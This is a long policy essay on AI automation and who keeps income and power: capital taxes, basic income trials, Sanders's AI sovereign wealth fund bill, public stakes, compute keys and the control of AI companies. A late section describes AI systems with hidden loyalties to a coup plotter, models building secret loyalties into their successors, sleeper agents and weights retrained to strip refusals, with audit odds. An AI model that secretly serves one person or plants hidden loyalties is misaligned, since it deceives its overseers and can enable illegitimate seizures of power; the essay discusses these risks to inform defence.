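In the Senate, Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of data centres, and Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy they use. In June, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-off tax that AI companies would pay in shares, which would give the public a stake in them. According to the Tax Foundation, a report by Sanders also recommends ending full deductions for equipment and taxing technology that automates work.

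These proposals are far from becoming law. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September, and current policy often favours AI companies, for example by exempting data centres from sales taxes. But Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both floated proposals to raise taxes on businesses that benefit from AI.

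### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

Trammell and Patel want a much more ambitious tax, a global one on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They consider it nearly the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as production still needed them.

His argument depends on how savers respond. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, investors who need a 12% return stop adding capital when capital per worker has grown ninefold and total wages have risen from 60 to 108. Now suppose the government takes 20% of the return. Investors who still need 12% after tax must earn 15% before tax, so they stop when capital per worker has grown only about threefold. Workers have fewer machines than they would without the tax, and total wages reach only 77.

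| | Total wages | Tax revenue | Workers' income if they get all the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 108 | 0 | 108 |
| 20% tax, and investors add less capital | 77 | 18 | 95 |
| 20% tax, and investors add as much as before | 108 | 43 | 151 |

If investors respond in this way, workers lose even if they receive all the revenue, but they gain a lot if investors carry on as before. Albrecht thinks the features that Trammell and Patel expect of AI make such a response more likely, because robots that can build more robots anywhere would make it easy to raise or cut investment. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but they could still save less and spend more.

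However, investors can't unbuild the machines they already have. Just after the government introduced the tax, the economy would look more like the last row of the table, then move towards the middle row as machines wore out. AI chips lose value quickly, so this might take only a few years.

Some rich people may not save any less when taxed. Trammell's example of two people competing to own the most capital suggests that they might care more about being ahead of each other than about the return. If a tax hit both equally, neither would have much reason to stop investing.

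Most of the disagreement disappears once machines can do all work. In the 100-person economy, everyone earns 1 whether there are 9,900 units of compute or half as many, so a tax that slowed the growth of compute would not lower wages. Trammell and Patel concede that it would still slow economic growth, and they expect it to do so more than it would today, because capital alone would drive growth. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether wages still depend on the amount of capital and, if they do, how much the tax would reduce saving.

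A flat consumption tax would raise money without discouraging saving, and in a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that it would be efficient in an economy that ran on capital alone. But people who saved more or earned higher returns would still come to own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel want to spread "real power" as well as income, which requires a tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They write that if income were all that mattered, the state might as well own all the capital and share out what it produced.

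Albrecht's argument is a reason to wait until wages no longer depend on capital before taxing it, but by then people would have much less power to demand the tax, because the owners of capital would be richer and would no longer need anyone's work. A country could reduce this risk by starting with taxes on rent and consumption, and by passing a law early that would automatically raise taxes on large fortunes as labour's share of income fell. The owners might still persuade a later government to repeal that law.

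### Moving capital abroad and leaving it to heirs

A country acting alone to tax capital might soon have little left to tax. If an investor had equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raised its tax, the investor might put all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the second country would then have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Factories that didn't need workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

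Large countries can currently pressure tax havens. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its tradition of banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Governments would therefore have a better chance of reaching an agreement before full automation. Saadoun sees an opportunity in a proposed United Nations tax treaty.

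Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes would discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. People tend to care more about what they will spend than about what they will leave behind, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The government could use the revenue to add to small inheritances, or to give every child some capital at birth. But it can collect an inheritance tax only when someone dies, so longer lives would weaken the tax, and so would trusts that hold a family's money for generations.

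Another proposal is to make rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. This would work like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. It would also subject more of the largest fortunes to a consumption tax.

### Paying everyone, or paying people to work

The simplest way to hand out the revenue is a universal basic income. Giving roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of GDP. A consumption tax of about 15% could pay for it at current levels of spending. Someone who spent less than $80,000 a year before tax would receive more than they paid in tax, so even a flat tax combined with an equal payment would redistribute money.

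Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would be enough to help societies through mass displacement. He would consider subsidising work instead, including work that gives people a sense of purpose but pays little now. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that payments should depend on work only if working has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. For example, a job might give someone's life more structure than they expect, or make society more stable.

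Subsidised work would not bring back the leverage that came with a job. If non-owners in the 100-person economy received their 19.8 only while they worked, a striker would lose 20.8, while output would fall by just 1. Under a basic income, the striker would keep the 19.8, so the subsidy would leave workers in a weaker position.

Trials give some idea of how people respond to regular payments. One of the largest in the United States gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the trial. Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else, and the quality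 of their jobs did not clearly improve.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave every adult in more than 100 villages about 75 cents a day. Banerjee and colleagues found in *Universal Basic Income* (2023) that people did not work less overall, though many moved from working for others to running their own small businesses. The Kenyans were much poorer than the Americans, and the extra money may have let them start businesses they could not afford before.

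Neither trial can show what would happen if nearly everyone lived on such payments. The recipients could still find jobs, and the money came from outside, so nobody had to pay a new tax to fund the payments. A small drop in working hours matters today, but it would hardly matter in an economy where output would fall by only 1% if everyone stopped working. The trials provide much less evidence about whether people would be content without work.

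The Kenyan results suggest that the effects of a basic income depend partly on how long people expect it to last. Some villages were promised 12 years of payments and others only two. After about two years, both groups had received similar amounts, but people with the longer promise had built up more business activity. If any new government could cancel a basic income, its effects might be closer to those of the two-year promise, even if the payments lasted for decades.

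## Public stakes in AI companies and other ways to spread ownership

A new government could end a basic income by repealing one law, but taking away shares that people already own would usually be harder, because property law protects shareholders, and because other investors would fear losing their own holdings. This is one reason to give the public part ownership of the capital, and not just a payment from the income it produces.

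In the 100-person economy with 9,900 units of compute, a 20% tax on compute income paid each person 19.8. A public fund that owned 20% of the compute could pay the same. If the stock of compute then doubled, the fund could pay each person 39.6, while a fixed basic income would remain at 19.8. The 20% tax could also pay 39.6, but it would miss much of the gain if companies reinvested everything. Shareholders would still gain as the share price rose, though they would lose if it fell.

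Shares may carry votes to elect the directors who run the company. But if the public owns its shares through a fund, the fund's managers cast the votes. Public ownership can therefore make everyone richer while a few people still control production.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to a state-owned investment fund until the fund owned half of the company. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

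Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also make companies give the fund a matching share for every share they issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it costs. The fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion although it pays nothing, while the earlier private owners' holding shrinks to $45 billion. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and some might build less. Under the cash-flow tax described earlier, the government would have paid part of the data centre's cost.

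The fund would hold half of every class of shares, so it would have half of the votes even in companies whose founders own shares with extra votes. Seven commissioners would cast those votes. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and at most four could belong to one party. The commission could block anything that needs a majority, and could pass it with any other shareholder's support. It would also put representatives on company boards. They would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when this cost shareholders money, including the public, which would be the largest shareholder.

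Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments or on things like healthcare and housing, but the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. It also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which could be a serious problem. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so to get $350 billion to the fund they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. AI developers currently have little profit to pay out, and they want to spend what they have on the next model.

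Fortune reported in June that Sanders had discussed the bill with other senators, but he still had no co-sponsors in late September.

### Smaller stakes, bought stakes and private accounts

President Trump has also said that the public should have a stake in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." As of June, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law set up for American children. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution"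 (giving people assets early on) to handing out cash.

The Trump administration has already taken stakes in companies such as Intel and US Steel, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies. In 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order can't create one.

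Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller stake than Sanders. In July the Financial Times reported that he was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). His 2021 essay went further, proposing that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and that every adult receive cash and company stock (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). After 27 years at that rate, the original owners would hold only about half of the company. People who sold their stock as soon as they got it would have no more capital than before.

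OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund among ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that OpenAI leaves open how to finance it, which may be the most important detail. If the American government borrowed $7 trillion at 4% interest to buy shares, taxpayers would owe $280 billion a year in interest, and the public would gain only if the shares returned more than 4% a year.

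Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses to three levels of unemployment. At around 5%, it would open existing individually owned capital accounts to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds, which buy a little of every large listed company. It mentions sovereign wealth funds and sharing equity only for unprecedented unemployment. Dario Amodei's essay of the same name lists "universal capital accounts" in a single line, as another vehicle for long-term support alongside a tax-funded basic income.

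These accounts are a form of universal basic capital, which means giving everyone productive assets. A child who gets $1,000 at birth would have about $3,400 at 18 if the account earned 7% a year, and about $26,600 if automation raised returns to 20%. A 50-year-old who has just lost a job could not wait 18 years for an account to grow. Account owners would not normally vote the shares, because index fund managers do that.

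Waiting for extreme unemployment before sharing equity would also make sharing it harder. By then, share prices would probably reflect most of the gains from automation, so a government would have to buy shares at those higher prices or take them from much richer owners.

### Stakes in return for public help

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company succeed. He would create it by expanding the existing UK Sovereign AI Fund. Control over access to electricity gives the state bargaining power. Britain has at least 500 data centres, and another 315 projects have applied for a grid connection, but companies such as Microsoft have been getting connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up a stake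 of a few per cent in a data centre to open it five years earlier.

Whether the stake carried votes would depend on the deal. Either way, the shareholders would have agreed to it, which avoids much of the fight over Sanders's bill. The stake would probably be small, because a company that disliked the terms could build somewhere else.

Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The clause involves no shares. The promise costs little to make early on, when no company expects to earn that much. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company has promised 20% of any profit above $1 trillion, or 1% of output. If it earned $3 trillion, it would give away $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world.

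The clause only helps if profits end up with the companies that signed. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, competition holds AI developers' combined profit to 0.06% of world output. With a threshold of 1%, they would give away nothing, even though the owners of chips, power plants and land might be making large profits. And if one company earned $3 trillion a year, it might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

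### What $7 trillion would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated the fund's size at current share prices and said a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a 50% stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, they are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, presumably chip makers and cloud providers.

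With a more cautious payout of 4%, the fund would yield $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each American resident. A poor family of four would welcome the money, but the total is less than 1% of GDP. The basic income of $1,000 a month described earlier would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. To pay for it with a 4% payout, the fund would need about $81 trillion, nearly six times the value of all the companies Sanders's office had in mind.

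A 5% stake would pay far less. At OpenAI's June valuation, 5% of the company is worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would come to $1.7 billion, or $5 per American.

The case for ownership depends on growth. The $7 trillion fund would take about 50 years to reach $81 trillion if it grew by 5% a year after its payouts, but about 13 years if full automation let it grow by 20% a year. The payments would therefore be largest if people had lost most of their wages to automation, which is when people would need the money.

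The $820 figure greatly understates how much such a fund would change who benefits from AI companies. Suppose Americans own these companies in the same proportions as they owned all publicly traded stock in 2023, and the fund treats everyone equally.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of the companies now | Share if a public fund held half |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 27.5% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 24% |
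| Next 40% | 6% | 23% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 25.5% |

The poorest half would go from owning almost nothing to having a claim on a quarter of the industry, but the commission would cast the votes that come with that stake on their behalf.

### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

Supporters of public funds often point to Alaska and Norway, which have both turned oil into lasting financial wealth. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska Permanent Fund's assets at $89 billion. Norway's fund, which dates from 1990, is worth well over $2 trillion, according to Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

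| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | State oil revenue | State oil and gas revenue | New shares in AI companies |
| Value per person | About $120,000 | Over $390,000 | About $20,000 |
| Main assets | A broad mix of investments | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies | Half of each large AI company |
| Normal yearly spending | About 5% of the fund's recent average value | About 3%, the return it expects after inflation | 5% of the fund's average value |
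| Who gets the money | The state budget and residents | The state budget | Congress would decide |

Of the two, only Alaska sends people money. Five per cent of $120,000 is $6,000, but the dividend in 2025 was $1,000, down 70% from $3,284 in 2022. Most of the rest went to the state budget. Alaska's politicians set the amount each year, and residents have no right to a particular share of what the fund earns. A fund that belongs to everyone can therefore leave people nearly as dependent on the government of the day as a basic income would.

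Norwegians get no cheque from the fund, but 3% of $390,000 is about $11,700 a person each year for public services. Norway could build the fund because the state already took most of the profit from its oil and did not need to spend it all at once, whereas the United States runs a deficit. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports that DeHaven makes a similar point about ownership. Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private investors.

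Sanders argues that AI is also a public resource, because developers trained it on the books, songs, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people. This is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't show why the right amount is half, or why a company that makes cooling equipment for servers should also pay. If people have a claim because they wrote part of the training data, many people who are not American have one too.

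### Public support and the main objections

In a June 2026 Verasight survey, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question mentioned that Sanders backed the idea. In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to have the power to block AI systems it considered too risky, which means that many respondents want public control as well as money. Supporting a proposal in a survey takes no effort, though, and the companies would campaign hard against a bill that had a chance of passing.

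The Policy Institute at King's College London found in May that 65% of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% expected the benefits to be shared fairly.

DeHaven mainly worries that the government could not be neutral towards companies it partly owned, because it buys from them, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason to make sure they never failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could pay for them with other money.

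Governments already profit from companies they regulate. A 21% corporate tax gives the American government about as much interest in a company's profits as a 21% stake without votes. A 50% stake would make this conflict of interest much larger, and dividends would extend it to voters. Suppose a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%. The $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5% payout would shrink by about $100 a person. People might still want the rule, but the companies could tell every household what it would cost them. Norway mostly avoids this problem by investing abroad, in companies it doesn't regulate. A fund that invested across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would also reduce the conflict, but it would receive a smaller share of the gains from AI.

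The American Action Forum is more concerned about the votes. A company that wanted to sell to AI developers might try to please the White House instead of making a better product. The fund's representatives, all with the same list of goals, would also sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive behaviour, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

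In the earlier insurance example, competition between two developers cut the price of processing a claim from almost $1.20 to about 20 cents. If one fund owned half of each developer, it would gain nothing when one took a customer from the other, and it would lose from every price cut. The public might then get a bigger dividend but pay for it through higher prices.

Sanders's bill offers some protection against abuse by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and letting the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Non-voting shares would be a simpler protection, but they would leave all decisions with the present owners. Whether voting or non-voting shares are worse depends on how much one trusts the government. Voters can replace a president but not the owners of an AI company. But a president who gained control of the commission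 would have influence over half the votes in every large AI company, as well as the kind of revenue that has helped rulers of oil states stay in office.

Some critics think AI shares cost too much. Ethan Zuckerman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending huge sums of investors' money. If share prices halved, Sanders's fund would be worth $3.5 trillion, and a 4% payout would be about $410 a person. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses. This is right in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still receive less. A fund that had borrowed to buy shares at their peak would be in much more trouble.

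Zuckerman also suspects that the companies want protection against regulation and Chinese competition. The owners of a company that gives away 5% of its shares still gain if favourable government treatment raises its value by more than about 5.3%, which one rule or large contract might do. If they gave away half, the value would have to more than double. There is therefore more reason to suspect this motive when companies freely offer small stakes than when they resist large ones. Altman was already proposing to share equity in 2021, before OpenAI had much to protect, so the offer may also reflect a real conviction.

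### People in countries without AI companies

An American fund would not help people in other countries, who might also lose wages to AI. The New Statesman writes that Britain, which lacks AI companies of its own, "can't even begin to have this kind of conversation". Byrne's proposal is one way to begin, since a country can ask for a stake in return for its power, land or data. But a stake in a data centre near Scunthorpe would not give Britain a share in the American company whose models run there.

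Any government can buy shares in listed foreign AI companies, as Norway does, but the countries that most need such stakes are the least able to afford them. If Sanders's fund belonged to the whole world, a 4% payout would come to about $34 a person. Even that would be worth having in the poorest countries, and it would grow if the companies did. Under a windfall clause, a company could send money abroad without a treaty, but only as long as its own government allowed it.

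### A claim on AI that people could withhold

None of these proposals gives ordinary people much power to refuse. Workers can withhold their labour, but someone who gets $820 a year from a fund can't take their part of the AI industry out of production. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, tries to address this by suggesting that people be given a claim on AI that they could withhold in the same way. Altman has floated a related idea, universal basic compute, in which everyone would get a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

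Suppose that each of the 100 people, including the ruler, holds a digital key needed to run 99 units of compute. If everyone but the ruler stops working and refuses to use their keys, output falls from 10,000 to 100. Without the keys, their refusal to work would reduce output by only about 1%. In theory, the keys give workers back more leverage than they ever had.

Under the earlier bargaining rule, however, the keys would help only if repression was costly too. They raise the cost of refusal from 99 to 9,900, but if machine guards can still force people to unlock their compute at a cost of 5, people can still extract at most 5. The keys would restore leverage only if the guards needed them too, so that a strike would also stop the machines that might break it. A ruler would therefore have a strong reason to hide chips that ran without keys, and someone would have to be able to check for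 them.

Another weakness is that poor people would be tempted to sell their keys, and a few buyers could soon own most of them. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes for this reason. A similar rule could let people rent out their compute for a few months at a time but not permanently give up their keys.

As in any strike, people would also have to act together and have something to live on while they did, because one person who withheld 99 units would lower output by about 1% and lose nearly all their income. The power would not always serve the majority. If a tenth of the population could switch off a tenth of the economy, it could press demands that everyone else opposed. Workers in power stations and ports have long had this kind of power, and societies have lived with it, partly through rules on when people may strike and which services must keep running.

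Such a system would be far easier to introduce while governments still need human soldiers and engineers, because once machines do both jobs, nobody in power would have a reason to share control.

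## Rules and technology choices that keep control over AI labour spread out

Compute keys would give people something new to withhold. Several economists would prefer to keep production dependent on people's work, so that people can still withhold their labour.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford economists behind the study of young workers described earlier, made this case in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. The trap is that once machines can imitate workers, those workers lose bargaining power and then lack the political power to change course. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is a poor way to create wealth. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had all the clay pots and horse-drawn carts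 they wanted but still lived far worse than people do now.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson draw a similar lesson from a thousand years of history. New machines made ordinary workers richer mainly when the machines created new tasks for people and workers were organised well enough to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to redirect AI research, and compare this with renewable energy, where subsidies and public pressure helped turn innovation away from fossil fuels.

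Drago and Laine point out that a company that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed its analysts, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. They expect most firms to stop hiring juniors, then lay people off level by level until only the top executives remain. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty could lose to a cheaper competitor, so steering firms away from replacing their staff would require taxes, subsidies or rules that applied to every firm.

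Such rules would be hard to write, because the same product can help one worker and replace another. The system that Drago and Laine imagine might let a firm's best analyst do the work of ten people, and the other nine may then lose their jobs. A regulator could not predict this by inspecting the software.

### The price of keeping people necessary

The earlier economy with two kinds of work gives a rough idea of the cost of reserving work for people. Suppose it has 100 people and 9,900 units of compute, and one person owns all the compute. The table compares full automation with a law that reserves the second kind of work for people.

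| | Second kind of work reserved for people | Full automation, no tax | Full automation, 20% tax on compute income, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,990 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Income of someone who owns no compute | 9.95 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Fall in output if everyone but the owner stops work | 90% | 1% | 1% |

The law reduces output to a fifth of what the economy could produce. Under it, people who own no compute earn much more than they would under full automation without a tax, but less than half of what they would have with the tax. Only the law leaves people able to stop the economy, but if income is all that matters, the tax is clearly better. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy if all national income ends up with owners of capital.

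Trammell and Patel object that nobody could keep labour a bottleneck permanently. In the example, a neighbour that allowed full automation would produce five times as much as the country with the law. If both then quadrupled their compute, the neighbour's output would quadruple while the other country's would only double. The country with the law would struggle to keep it, because the neighbour could eventually afford a much larger army, and owners of capital would have an ever stronger reason to move there or lobby for repeal.

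In *Steering Technological Progress*, Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek present a model in which steering technology is worth more when a country is bad at redistributing income. As technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering rises at first, then falls past a certain point, where redistribution becomes the better policy. This makes steering a policy for a transition. Their reasoning concerns welfare more than control.

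Delaying automation by even a few years could do a great deal to keep control spread out, if people still had the leverage to bargain for lasting protections during that time. A government could cheaply delay it somewhat by ending tax rules that favour machines, or by funding research on tools for nurses and electricians. The research would cause much less delay if it also taught developers how to automate those jobs.

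A country could also reserve a small number of powerful posts for people and let machines do everything else. It might require human officers to command military units, human judges to sign warrants and human officials to certify elections. If 5 of the 100 people held such posts and produced nothing, output under full automation would fall by only 0.05%. These people could still stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, but only if the machines would not act without their approval. That would depend on what developers had trained the machines to do, and on who could change it.

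### Several suppliers, shared access and open models

In the long term, Drago and Laine want AI systems that answer directly to individual users, so that everyone controls a part of the AI economy. Altman repeated his call for widely distributed AI when OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But a company can distribute a product widely and still keep the best version for itself.

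Wide access would do more to spread control if it covered the strongest systems. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing these systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Congress could then use a model as capable as the president's to examine a proposed law or look for signs of an illegal plan. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single government could switch off most of the world's advanced AI.

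Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only part of the force. How much this helps depends on how much of the force a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering systems that secretly obey a plotter. With one supplier, the risk is 5%. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the machines, a plotter who needs most of them must compromise at least two suppliers, and the risk falls to about 0.7%. But if a third of the machines is enough, one compromised supplier is sufficient, and the risk rises to about 14%.

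Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Buying AI systems from several suppliers therefore helps mainly if the systems not involved in a coup would resist it. It would also do little against a head of state who openly ordered every supplier to build systems that put the head of state's commands first.

Releasing a model's weights spreads control further than any of these arrangements, since neither the developer nor the government can take the model back. This also makes a mistaken release more dangerous. If one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a mass killing, a model that a billion people could run would reach 100 such people. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and block accounts, but it can do neither when people download the weights and run the model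 themselves.

Open release also conflicts with attempts to limit what AI will do. Someone with the weights and enough skill can retrain a model so that it no longer refuses illegal requests. A would-be dictator could do this as easily as a terrorist could, and would probably have more compute to run the retrained model.

One compromise is to release a model's weights after a delay, once defenders have had time to use the model to find software flaws or prepare for biological attacks. The faster AI improves, the less independence an old model gives its users, so this would work best if progress were slow or defenders were quick. Drago and Laine's plan starts with defences because they think better protection against AI catastrophes would weaken the security argument for putting all AI under central control.

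### What AI should refuse to do for its operator

Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse them too, and writing this requirement into contracts with governments and the public documents that describe how a model should behave. Systems that do AI research would also have to refuse to bypass security or build hidden loyalties into other models.

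The second rule matters because AI models could pass a hidden loyalty on to their successors. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could then build the same loyalty into the models it helped design, until one of them was running military robots. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

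AI systems that obey the law could still take some steps towards a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company want their new system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Management overrules them, arguing that this would make the system less productive. The system then follows an instruction to put a secret loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids it.

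A deeper problem is that rulers can change the law. A dictator with a compliant parliament could make it a crime to organise a protest, and an AI police force that always followed the law would enforce it. Human police might hesitate, or warn a neighbour before an arrest. Developers could train AI to refuse lawful but atrocious orders, but they would then be deciding for a whole country what counts as an atrocity. Training AI to put the law first leaves that decision to legislatures and courts, which is a good default in a democracy but a bad one in a dictatorship.

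An AI that stopped whenever the law was unclear could also leave an army helpless during an attack, while one that always proceeded would be easy to deceive with a false emergency. Armies would therefore need to decide in advance which actions can wait an hour for a judge.

Outsiders would need a way to check that a model follows these rules. An audit for hidden loyalties might examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. If each audit finds a hidden loyalty 80% of the time, three fully independent audits would all miss it less than 1% of the time. Audits that used the same method could all miss it much more often, because they would tend to miss the same loyalties. Auditors also need deep access to the model, and giving that access to each additional team creates another chance for someone to steal it. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders may be unable to detect a loyalty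 at all if one company's AI is far more advanced than theirs.

Auditing only the models on sale would miss some of the danger, because a company could do the most with a model it never released. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute. For example, a legislature would want to know if a laboratory moved half of its compute from customers to weapons research. The same information would help competitors and foreign spies, so companies might reveal the details only to a few officials and auditors, who would gain some power from having it.

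Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out, if the law protects them from dismissal and lawsuits. But this check is weaker when fewer people know about a project. If each insider has a 5% chance of speaking up, a secret shared by 100 people will almost certainly come out. The chance falls to about 40% with ten people and 10% with two. As AI takes over the work inside a laboratory, fewer people could use the legal protection, so it would have to be stronger to compensate.

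A leader could defeat all these rules by removing them first. Forethought accepts this, but thinks some would be hard for one person to undo, such as contract terms enforced by the software itself. It also wants security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from obtaining a model without its safeguards. Even rules a leader could in principle remove could help, because many people consider seizing power only when they see an easy opportunity.

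### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the models would apply most of these rules, so it matters who can overrule their executives. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed that October before selling shares, its founders and a trust divide the votes between them.

A single Class F share in Anthropic carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share, which pays them nothing. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, and the filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If a public wealth fund bought every ordinary share, it would receive a great deal of money but still not have a majority of the vote.

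*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. These figures imply that the seven own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Under this structure, that would spread income but not control, because they would still have the 50.1% of the vote after their stake fell to about 2%.

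If a majority of the founders can't agree, the votes of the Class F share follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While all seven remain, four make a majority, but if only three remained, two could cast more than half of the votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits what Anthropic's founders can do. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of its seven directors through another special share. The founders control the election of the other three. In October, four of the trust's five seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

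The trustees can replace directors, but they have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can't order the company to hold back a model. It is unclear whether the directors have to approve a dangerous release. The law professor Kevin Frazier said he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to them, and he called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

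An empty board seat can also weaken the trust. In early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have settled an even split over one of his own decisions.

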